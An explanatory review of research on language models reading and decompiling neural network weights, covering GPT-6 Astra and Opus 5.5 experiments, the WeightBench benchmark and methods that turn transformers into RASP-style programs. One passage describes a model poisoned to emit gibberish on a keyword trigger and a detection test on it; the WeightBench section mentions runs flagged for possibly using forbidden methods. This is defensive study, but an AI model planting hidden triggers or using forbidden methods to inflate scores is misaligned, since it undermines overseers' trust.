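According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Rikiya Takehi and collaborators published a blog post about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 2 November 2026. The post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, claims that Astra, which nobody had fine-tuned for the task, can read, repair and write the weights of small networks. Most of the experiments used one to four attempts and had no controls for guessing.

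In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5. He trained new networks for all the reading tasks and set the grading rules in advance.

| Question about the network | Astra, as Takehi and colleagues report | Opus 5.5, in Kundu's replication |
|---|---|---|
| Which game does it play? | 4 of 4 games | 3 of 4 games, in 14 of 20 attempts |
| What shape does it draw? | 3 of 3 shapes | Answered "handwritten digits" in 11 of 21 runs |
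| What language was it trained on? | 6 of 6 attempts | Answered "English" in all 15 runs |
| Which attention heads copy earlier text? | Exactly right for 3 models | Included the right head in all 15 runs |
| Which of two language models flatters its users? | 0 of 4 attempts from weights alone | 6 of 6 runs |

The networks and the available information differed, so the two columns can't be used to rank the models. They do suggest that some questions are easier to answer from weights than others. Kundu's small transformers had learned English, Python or romanised Japanese, so the answer "English" was wrong for two of the three. But Opus 5.5 reliably found a copying head in the same transformers, even though Kundu had removed the embeddings.

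Finding such a head is the more relevant skill for a decompiler, and a language model can use prior knowledge to do it. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* notes that Astra found copying heads by multiplying weight matrices from different parts of the transformer, a technique from Elhage and colleagues that the prompt had not mentioned. These products don't depend on the residual stream's basis, so a language model that knows the technique can avoid a problem that Baker's decompiler had to learn to handle. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that Astra's abilities probably emerged only because its training had included earlier experiments by people.

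The nearest thing to decompilation in this work is an experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, by researchers at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra had written a network that plays a small version of the video game Breakout, and the researchers asked Astra and Opus 5.5, separately, to translate the network into Python. Both had the game's rules and source code and could analyse the weights with Python, but they were told not to run the network.

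Both programs produced the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tested. Their intermediate steps also matched each other and the notes Astra made when it designed the network. Two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. The match with the design is stronger evidence than the matching moves, since different programs could produce the same moves. In a further test, the language models were given no information about the game, and their programs still reproduced the network's output for every board situation.

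This result needed no training on example networks, but the network was unusually easy to read. It is a feed-forward network, not a transformer, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. Its decision units have weights of 200 to 1,000, so they are always fully on or fully off, much like Tracr's attention. Opus 5.5 had written another Breakout network with decision weights of only about 3, and programs decompiled from that one were exact only for states that can occur in a real game. An ordinarily trained Breakout network uses nearly all its weights, and half of them are smaller than 0.08.

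*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) compares language models on a larger set of 42 tasks in five tracks: reading weights, repairing networks, writing new ones, recognising impossible edits, and compressing networks without data. The ten reading tasks include naming the environment in which a network learned to act, and finding heads that continue repeated patterns in transformers without embeddings. The language models can use Python for analysis but must not run the network. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the overall score is the average of the five tracks.

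| Language model | Reading score | Overall score | Runs set to zero pending review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 0.928 | 0.568 on 38 tasks | 7 of 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.744 | 0.535 on 42 tasks | 11 of 77 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.671 | 0.402 on 42 tasks | 7 of 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.656 | 0.466 on 42 tasks | 1 of 77 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 0.470 | 0.215 on 42 tasks | 13 of 42 |

On the 38 tasks that GPT-6.1-sol attempted, Opus 5.5 scored 0.546 overall, close to GPT-6.1-sol's score, although GPT-6.1-sol did much better at reading. An automatic audit flags runs that may have used forbidden methods, and these score zero until a person reviews them. Nobody had reviewed any of the flagged runs, so all the scores are lower bounds. Review could narrow or widen the gap in reading scores, depending on which tracks the flagged runs belong to.

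The benchmark also includes a control that decompilers need. Marasini and colleagues rotate or reorder a network's internal coordinates before showing it to a language model, so the language model can't succeed by remembering where a published network stores something.

### When a familiar answer replaces reading

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tried to separate what Opus 5.5 reads in a network's weights from what it assumes. He trained image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters and gave Opus their weights as text, without tools or class names. Some had learned CIFAR-10, a widely used image dataset. In those classifiers, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 stand for vehicles and the other six for animals.

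Given one of these networks, Opus named CIFAR-10 with 90% confidence. It had found a real pattern in the output layer's weights that separates the vehicle outputs from the animal outputs. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 without changing anything else the network computes. Opus found the same division in its new place but still assumed the standard class order. It interpreted nine pairs of classes, all incorrectly, and mistook the automobile and truck outputs for deer and horse.

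He also shuffled the values within each array of weights, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 7.8%, slightly below chance. Opus correctly reported that the division between vehicles and animals was missing. It still guessed CIFAR-10, now with 45% confidence, and said it did so partly because the dataset is so common. A test that scored only the dataset's name would have counted this answer as correct, since the shuffled weights came from a CIFAR-10 network.

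The same habit led to wrong names when the dataset was less familiar. One network classified satellite images into six kinds of land cover with 99.6% accuracy. Opus identified a feature for dark green that favours output 4 and concluded that this output meant "frog", when it meant trees.

These are mostly single runs, and working through 125,000 numbers without a calculator may be too much for any reader, so Ahmed's experiments don't show that Opus is unable to follow a computation from layer to layer. But other tests produced similar errors. The Turing Institute researchers trained networks on three games of their own and showed them to Astra. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, where the player hits moles as they pop up, Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts. But it described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, when the player actually has to stand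 still to hit it. A person can see the positions of the holes by plotting the first layer of weights, but the rule isn't visible there, and Astra seems to have supplied a more common one.

A reader can also give the right verdict for the wrong reason. The same researchers trained a language model to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared, then tested whether Astra could tell it apart from a clean model using only the weights. When the poisoned examples were spread throughout training, Astra chose correctly in all ten attempts but never found the keyword. Its explanation identified the trigger as some rare tokens that the model seemed to have been trained on, but these probably came from the gibberish.

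### From small networks to compressed RASP models

None of these studies reports a test on RASP programs or transformers compiled from them, and none varies superposition. The image classifiers and game networks have no known program. Mehta and colleagues' transformers and Astra's Breakout network have a known design, but language models wrote them with readability or simple rules in mind.

For compiled transformers, the equivalent of Ahmed's reordered classes would be a program that closely resembles a familiar one. A language model may well recognise the four-line sorting program from Tracr's library. The version that sorts in descending order compiles to the same layers and heads, so a model that relies on familiarity would probably return the original program. The error would show only in the arrangement of the weights that compare numbers.

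Superposition could make this kind of error more frequent, even for a reader that weighs its evidence perfectly. Suppose that 95% of programs with this architecture sort in ascending order and 5% in descending order. In clean weights, the evidence from a descending program might be 1,000 times as likely under descending order as under ascending order. The odds of descending order are then 1,000 × 5/95, or about 53 to 1, and the reader answers correctly. If interference reduces the factor from 1,000 to 10, the odds fall to about 0.53 to 1, and ascending order becomes the better guess even though the evidence still favours descending order. Such a reader could keep a high average score on compressed models by returning typical programs, so a fair test would score unusual programs separately.

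A language model that knows Tracr's rules and can run Python could write code that applies them backwards, the approach that Baker rejected. Its success on freshly compiled weights would then be weak evidence that it could succeed on compressed ones.

Size is a serious obstacle for a language model reading weights without tools. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and Yang that Astra read networks with 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. Kundu measured between 2.6 and 4.6 tokens per weight, depending on the number format. A transformer with 30,000 parameters, roughly the size that Thurnherr and Riesen decompiled, would take up 79,000 to 139,000 tokens. For a freshly compiled model, a researcher could avoid most of those tokens by listing only the nonzero weights. This would not help after compression, which makes the matrices dense.

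Fine-tuning might combine the advantages of both approaches. iter.ca's *weight oracles notes*, a personal blog post, proposes training many networks to follow known flow charts, then training a weight reader to recover the flow chart from the weights. It mentions the decompilation of Tracr models as a precedent. RASP generators already produce hundreds of thousands of programs with matching weights, and feeding in one row at a time, as Kabra and colleagues do, would keep the input short. No published study appears to have fine-tuned a pretrained language model on such pairs of weights and programs.

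## Extracting programs by rewriting or constraining the transformer

Two other approaches extract a program without using a trained decompiler or a language model to interpret the network. One uses algebra to rewrite an ordinary trained transformer as a program, then removes the parts that hardly affect the output. The other trains a transformer under constraints so tight that its weights translate directly into code.

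### Rewriting a transformer in D-RASP

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* rewrites small GPT-2-style transformers in a language called D-RASP (decompiled RASP). The language has four operations:

- *select* compares two variables and gives a score to each pair of positions. A matrix in the program holds the score for every combination of query value and key value.
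- *aggregate* adds up any number of selectors, applies a softmax, and uses the resulting weights to average a variable over the current and earlier positions.
- *element_wise_op* applies a function to the variables at a single position.
- *project* multiplies a variable by a matrix to score each possible next token.

A selector in standard RASP contains only true or false values, but one in D-RASP contains arbitrary scores, so it can describe the uneven attention of a trained head. The matrices and functions can also be arbitrary, and they count as part of the program.

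Every program starts with the variables *token* and *pos*, which encode the token and the position as one-hot vectors. Let E be the embedding matrix with one row per token, and P the matrix with one row per position. If t and p are the two one-hot vectors at a position, the residual stream there starts as tE + pP. A first-layer head therefore computes this score for positions i and j:

(tᵢE + pᵢP) W_QK (tⱼE + pⱼP)ᵀ = tᵢ(E W_QK Eᵀ)tⱼᵀ + tᵢ(E W_QK Pᵀ)pⱼᵀ + pᵢ(P W_QK Eᵀ)tⱼᵀ + pᵢ(P W_QK Pᵀ)pⱼᵀ

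Each of the four terms becomes a *select*. The matrix E W_QK Eᵀ, for example, lists the score for every pair of tokens.

The head then averages the stream over positions. The average of tE + pP is (average of t)E + (average of p)P, so the program can represent it with two new variables, an averaged token and an averaged position. Later heads average these variables again. Each variable's name records where it started and which heads it has passed through. A feed-forward layer becomes an *element_wise_op* on all the variables so far, and its output starts a new path.

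Layer normalisation gets in the way of this separation, because its rescaling makes the contribution of one variable depend on all the others. The researchers replace the number it divides by with a constant:

(x − x̄)γ / √(σ²(x) + ε) + β  →  (x − x̄)γ′ + β

Here x̄ and σ² are the mean and variance of the coordinates, γ and β are learned weights, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The new constant γ′ absorbs the division.

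The researchers prove that if this replacement is exact, the D-RASP program gives the same outputs as the transformer, and the residual stream at every layer is a linear function of the program's variables. In practice the replacement is only approximate, and for some transformers it changes the output too much. The researchers cite a finding by Baroni and colleagues that fine-tuning can make trained language models satisfy the assumption with little loss of performance.

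### Cutting 16 million lines to three

The exact program is usually far too long to read. A transformer with one layer and four heads starts with two variables, and its heads add eight more. The researchers try to split the feed-forward layer into separate functions, one for each of the ten variables, which brings the total to 20. Each further layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so a four-layer transformer ends with 20,000. The number of selectors grows even faster, because each head needs one for every pair of variables. The exact program has 56 lines for one layer and 16,201,616 lines for four.

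To shorten it, the researchers give each connection in the transformer a trainable gate. Closing a gate replaces the value on that connection with a learned constant, so the receiving layer gets no information about the input from it. Training minimises

L = D_KL + λ × (expected number of open gates),

where D_KL measures how much the predictions change. A larger λ produces a shorter but less faithful program, so the researchers try many values.

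They first prune connections between whole heads and feed-forward layers, then individual paths through the remaining connections, and finally the selectors within each head, so they never write out all 16 million lines. When the task is to find the most frequent symbol in a string, the 56-line and 16-million-line programs both shrink to the same three lines.

The researchers then try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with primitives from a small library. A matrix might become "key equals query" or "key equals query minus one". A feed-forward function might become "leave the input unchanged" or "put a 1 on the largest entry and 0 on the rest". If no primitive fits a function, it stays in the program as a neural network, and the researchers examine which inputs produce which outputs.

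A decompilation succeeds if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program's predictions match the transformer's at every position scored in training. This test compares only outputs, but the program is built mostly from the transformer's own parts, so a match is better evidence of a shared algorithm than it would be for a program written independently. The evidence is still not conclusive, because the program's learned constants and refitted feed-forward functions could let it produce the same outputs in a different way.

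### A program for nested brackets

One of the transformers learned to recognise correctly nested brackets, with *a* as the opening bracket, *b* as the closing bracket, and at most four brackets open at once. It has one layer, two heads and 256 dimensions. At every position it must predict all the symbols that could come next, including the end of the string. The extracted program has four lines:

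```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1    = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The *aggregate* in line 1 has no selector, so it gives equal weight to every position so far. The variable *a1* therefore holds the fractions of start tokens, of *a*'s and of *b*'s.

Line 2 turns these fractions into a score for each possible next symbol. The researchers examined its behaviour on sample inputs and found three rules:

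- *a* gets a positive score if the fraction of *a*'s minus the fraction of *b*'s is less than four times the fraction of start tokens.
- *b* gets a positive score if there are more *a*'s than *b*'s.
- The end of the string gets a positive score if there are equally many of both.

Line 3 passes the scores on unchanged. Line 4 converts each score to a number between 0 and 1, which is above 1/2 if the score is positive. The program predicts every symbol whose number is above 1/2.

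| Input so far | Fractions of start, *a*, *b* | (*a* − *b*) / start | Possible next symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | *a*, end |
| start a b | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | *a*, end |
| start a a b | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1 | *a*, *b* |
| start a a a a | 1/5, 4/5, 0 | 4 | *b* |

The third column is the number of open brackets. The program needs the start token to distinguish "aab", which leaves one bracket open, from "aabaab", which leaves two, because two thirds of the symbols are *a*'s in both strings. The start token occurs exactly once, so its fraction is the amount a single symbol contributes to the average. Tracr's counting head uses the same trick, but here the transformer learned it in training.

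The result is very readable, but the rules are partly the researchers' own work. Line 2 is still a neural network, and the rules are their description of what it does.

*Decompiling Transformers* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues) also presents a program extracted from a sorting transformer. The transformer receives a list of numbers and a separator, then writes the sorted list one number at a time. A *select* favours the smallest number larger than the current one, and a feed-forward function turns the resulting average into a single choice. Tracr's four-line program instead finds each number's position by counting. A test that checked for Tracr's program would have marked the extracted one wrong, even though it describes what this transformer seems to do.

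### Short programs and longer inputs

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn* gave some reason to expect short programs in ordinary trained transformers. It proposed that if a short RASP program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will tend to handle longer ones. A rule such as "attend to the previous position" works at any length, while a collection of special cases may fail on lengths that training didn't cover. But even if a short program exists, the transformer might have learned something else, and extracting the program it learned makes it possible to check.

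*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* trained transformers on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as copying, sorting and addition, and on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. The transformers had one, two or four layers, one to four heads per layer, and 16, 64 or 256 dimensions. They were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on longer inputs of up to 150. For each task, the researchers kept the transformer that did best on the longer inputs and some others for comparison.

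| | Tasks where the best transformer handled longer inputs | Decompiled | Tasks where it did not | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The contrast also appears between two transformers trained to copy a list of distinct numbers, both of which were perfect on lengths seen in training. The one with two layers and 64 dimensions was 99.1% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens, and the researchers could decompile it. The one with four layers and 256 dimensions got none of those inputs right, and decompilation failed.

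Part of this contrast may come from how the researchers measured success. The program has to match the transformer on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including those where the transformer fails and its answers may be erratic. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure using only short inputs for six transformers that were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones. Three now passed the first stage, where the constant for layer normalisation has to work. The other three still failed, and erratic answers on long inputs cannot explain those failures.

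Handling longer inputs and being decompilable are also less closely linked than they appear in the table. The researchers trained ten more transformers, with different random seeds, for each of the eight algorithmic tasks in the first column. In five of the tasks, the number that handled longer inputs equalled the number that could be decompiled. For copying strings in which each pair of neighbouring symbols is unique, all ten handled longer inputs but only seven could be decompiled. For finding the majority in three interleaved strings, two could be decompiled although none reached the 90% accuracy required on the longest inputs.

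The researchers treat failure on transformers that can't handle longer inputs as evidence about those transformers rather than a weakness of the method. That is plausible, but failure can also come from the method's assumptions. Five transformers solved their formal language perfectly at every tested length but still needed ordinary layer normalisation. One of them had learned nested brackets with a maximum depth of three. The method decompiled the transformers for depths two, four and twelve, so a short program almost certainly exists for depth three too, though this transformer may not run it.

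The extracted programs were fairly stable where the method worked. Pruning ten transformers trained to find the most frequent symbol produced seven different circuits, but all ten transformers yielded the same program. This is possible because a D-RASP program doesn't specify which head or layer carries out an operation.

### Where the interference goes

D-RASP names its variables by token, position and path, so an interpreter doesn't have to search the residual stream for feature directions. The number of lines in a program depends on how many layers and heads the transformer has, but not on how many dimensions. Changing the basis of the residual stream doesn't affect the program, since matrices such as E W_QK Eᵀ stay the same.

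Rewriting a transformer as a D-RASP program handles much of the superposition in how it stores tokens and positions. The two-layer copying transformer has only 64 dimensions for 150 numbers, several special tokens and all the positions, so their directions have to overlap. The D-RASP program gives each number its own coordinate and moves the overlap into the matrices.

The three letters at 120 degrees from one another provide a simple example. If W_QK is the identity matrix, the scores are

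E Eᵀ =

| | first letter | second letter | third letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **first letter** | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| **second letter** | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| **third letter** | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

A softmax gives the same weights if every score in a row increases by the same amount. Adding 1/2 to every score gives 3/2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, which is the rule "key equals query" multiplied by 3/2. In this symmetric case, the interference has no effect on attention.

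The interference doesn't cancel exactly in general. With 64 dimensions, E W_QK Eᵀ has rank at most 64, while an exact equality rule for 150 numbers has rank 150. Adding a constant to each row can raise the rank by only one. The exact program for the copying transformer must therefore contain some interference, which the researchers remove when they substitute the primitive "key equals query". The resulting program still met the 90% threshold, so the interference had little effect on the predictions. But this case is favourable because only one token and one position are active at a time in the original embedding.

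An extracted program can still be hard to understand because it is long. If a transformer relies on many paths, pruning can't reduce it to a few lines, however well the variables are named. The transformers that couldn't handle longer inputs often remained dense after pruning, even when the researchers kept ordinary layer normalisation. Individual variables can also be large. One program for copying strings with unique pairs has a variable with an entry for every possible sequence of three symbols, which would mean 8,000 entries for an alphabet of 20.

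More of the difficulty lies in the feed-forward layers. The theorem allows an *element_wise_op* to be any function, so the translation can copy a whole feed-forward layer into the program without explaining it. That function outputs a vector in the transformer's original coordinates. If the layer computes several features and stores them in overlapping directions, the translation does not separate them.

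The researchers could split most of the feed-forward layers, and 88% of the remaining functions had only one path as input. But they could replace only 19% of these functions with primitives, compared with 34% of the *select* operations and 30% of the *project* operations. A function without a primitive can still be understandable when its output leads directly to scores for named symbols, as in the bracket program. It is harder to interpret if its output passes through an attention head into another feed-forward layer, because the variable in between may have no named coordinates. The researchers did not encounter such a variable in their extracted programs, but RASP programs can easily produce one, for instance by applying a Map, aggregating the result and applying another Map.

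Compiled transformers would therefore be a useful test. The researchers applied the method only to ordinarily trained transformers, for which nobody knows the correct program. Tracr's models have no layer normalisation, so the theorem would hold exactly for them, provided that *aggregate* may also use later positions where the compiled program does. The histogram program would become something like this:

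```
s1     = select(q=token, k=token, op=A)
a1     = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
m1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits = project(m1)
```

At the first l in "hello", *a1* would be one third start token and two thirds l, and the function in the third line would convert this into a count of 2. *SelectorWidth* no longer appears by name, so an interpreter would still have to recognise it from the combination of the other operations. Compressing the residual stream would change the numbers in A and the function but not the variables *token* and *a1*. A researcher could then measure how far the stream can be compressed before the method finds the wrong rule.

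### Transformers with separate slots for every variable

A researcher can also prevent superposition by giving every variable its own dimensions. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers under this and several other constraints, then converted them into Python.

In their transformers, each head writes its result to new coordinates instead of adding it to existing ones. If every variable has k possible values, a transformer with L layers of H attention heads ends with a residual stream of (2 + L × H) × k dimensions, where the 2 stands for the token and the position. The smallest example in the paper has two layers with one head each and variables with ten values, so its residual stream has 40 dimensions.

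Three further constraints make the operations readable:

- A head reads exactly one variable as the query, one as the key and one as the value.
- A table assigns each query value exactly one key value. The head attends to the nearest position with that key value, or to the first token if there is none.
- A feed-forward layer reads only two variables, so for categorical variables a lookup table with k² entries describes it completely.

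Friedman and colleagues also added heads that count matching positions, much like *SelectorWidth*.

Gradient descent can't directly choose which variable a head should read, because the choice is discrete. The researchers therefore learn a probability for each option and sample weighted mixtures of the options during training. They gradually sharpen the samples until each puts almost all its weight on one option. After training, they keep the most probable option for each choice and translate the resulting model into a program that behaves identically.

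The conversion depends on these constraints, so the method can't decompile an ordinary transformer. Friedman and colleagues borrowed several ideas from Tracr, but they decompiled only transformers they had trained themselves, not Tracr's output.

They tested it on the tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to introduce RASP, with at most 16 tokens for the two bracket tasks and eight for the others. Removing redundant code made the programs much shorter but still left them long:

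| Task | Token-level accuracy | Lines of Python | Lines after removing redundant code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.79% | 1,893 | 713 |
| Histogram | 100.0% | 324 | 160 |
| Count tokens with the same histogram value | 98.40% | 1,309 | 423 |
| Sort | 99.83% | 1,503 | 635 |
| Order tokens by frequency | 75.69% | 1,880 | 666 |
| Brackets of one type | 99.30% | 9,975 | 892 |
| Brackets of two types | 99.09% | 5,406 | 733 |

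The line counts include library functions and long lists of cases, so they exaggerate the difference from the two-line RASP histogram. But the learned algorithms are often more complicated too. In a smaller sorting program of about 300 lines, one head attends to a 1 from positions near the start of the list and to a 4 from later positions. It then makes those numbers more likely outputs at those positions. This is a rule of thumb for short lists with few possible values, not a general sorting algorithm. Preventing superposition made the rule easy to find but did not make the transformer learn a simple program.

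The one-to-one table also makes it difficult to express "less than", the comparison that Tracr's sorting program starts with. In early experiments, Friedman and colleagues let a query value match several key values. Accuracy was similar, but the programs were harder to understand.

Ordinary transformers were more accurate on most of these tasks. The gap grew with input length and the number of possible tokens, and exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. The researchers attribute the gap more to training than to a lack of expressive power. Their experiment with reversing strings supports this. A two-layer solution existed, but transformers with random starting weights reached only about 24% accuracy. When the researchers set the attention heads and the inputs of the feed-forward layer by hand and trained the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9% and the third 80.8%. Leaving even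 one part of the attention heads to training could bring accuracy below 45%.

The constraints hurt performance less on some language tasks. The constrained transformer had an F1 score of 76.1 at finding the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer. On four text classification tasks, the two were within three percentage points of each other. For such tasks, the researchers describe the result as more a collection of readable features than a single readable algorithm.

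### Extracting formulas from the Discrete Transformer

An earlier method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis; Michaud and colleagues, 2024), extracts programs from trained recurrent networks, which update one internal state as they read a sequence. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes how MIPS trains an autoencoder to approximate the network's state with whole numbers, then searches for formulas that relate them. Recurrent networks have no attention patterns to interpret, but the whole-number approximation makes MIPS unsuitable for tasks with continuous values.

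Zhang and colleagues wanted to extract formulas from a transformer and considered superposition a major obstacle. Their Discrete Transformer builds on Friedman and colleagues' design but stores a single number in each slot. An attention head can only copy a number from one position to another, and a small feed-forward network usually reads two numbers and writes one. The model's output is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the residual stream. As in Friedman and colleagues' method, training gradually turns soft choices into definite ones.

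The researchers test whether each attention head copies from a position a fixed distance away, such as the previous one, or picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window. Some heads fit neither pattern, but these had no real influence on the output. For each feed-forward network, the researchers record inputs and outputs and use symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits the data.

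One task is to decide whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. Let x be the current bit and y the previous one. The extracted program computes

v = 3.57(x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61

and then outputs −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17y. (Two heads copy y, and their weights of 0.10 and 0.07 add up to 0.17.) Multiplying this out gives approximately

x + y − 2xy,

which is 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones. The program is short and exact after rounding, though it is algebra rather than the rule a person would probably write.

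Zhang and colleagues tested 24 tasks with whole-number answers. The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer had an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of them, and MIPS had reached that accuracy on 21. The Discrete Transformer's other four scores were 0.99 for binary addition, 0.98 for balanced brackets, 0.67 for dividing by three and 0.02 for a simulation of magnetic motion. On five further tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average and a falling object, the root mean squared error was always below 0.01.

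These results apply to tasks that suit the method, because the researchers took most tasks from the MIPS benchmark but left out those whose rules their formula search can't express, such as recognising palindromes. They acknowledge that their attention heads and small feed-forward networks limit what a transformer can compute. Combining information from many positions may require more layers as the input gets longer, whereas a single head in an ordinary transformer can average over the entire input.

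The constraints also influence which algorithm the transformer learns. For the larger of two neighbouring numbers, the Discrete Transformer normally learned the formula y + ReLU(x − y). When Zhang and colleagues removed the feed-forward networks, it learned an attention head that copies the larger number instead. In a simulation of a spring, it normally learned

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ.

When the researchers hid the two previous outputs, it learned

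yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁,

which follows from applying the first formula twice. In both cases, the training task was the same and the extracted program was correct, but the program depended on the architecture. A program extracted from a constrained transformer is therefore poor evidence of how an ordinary transformer solves the same task.
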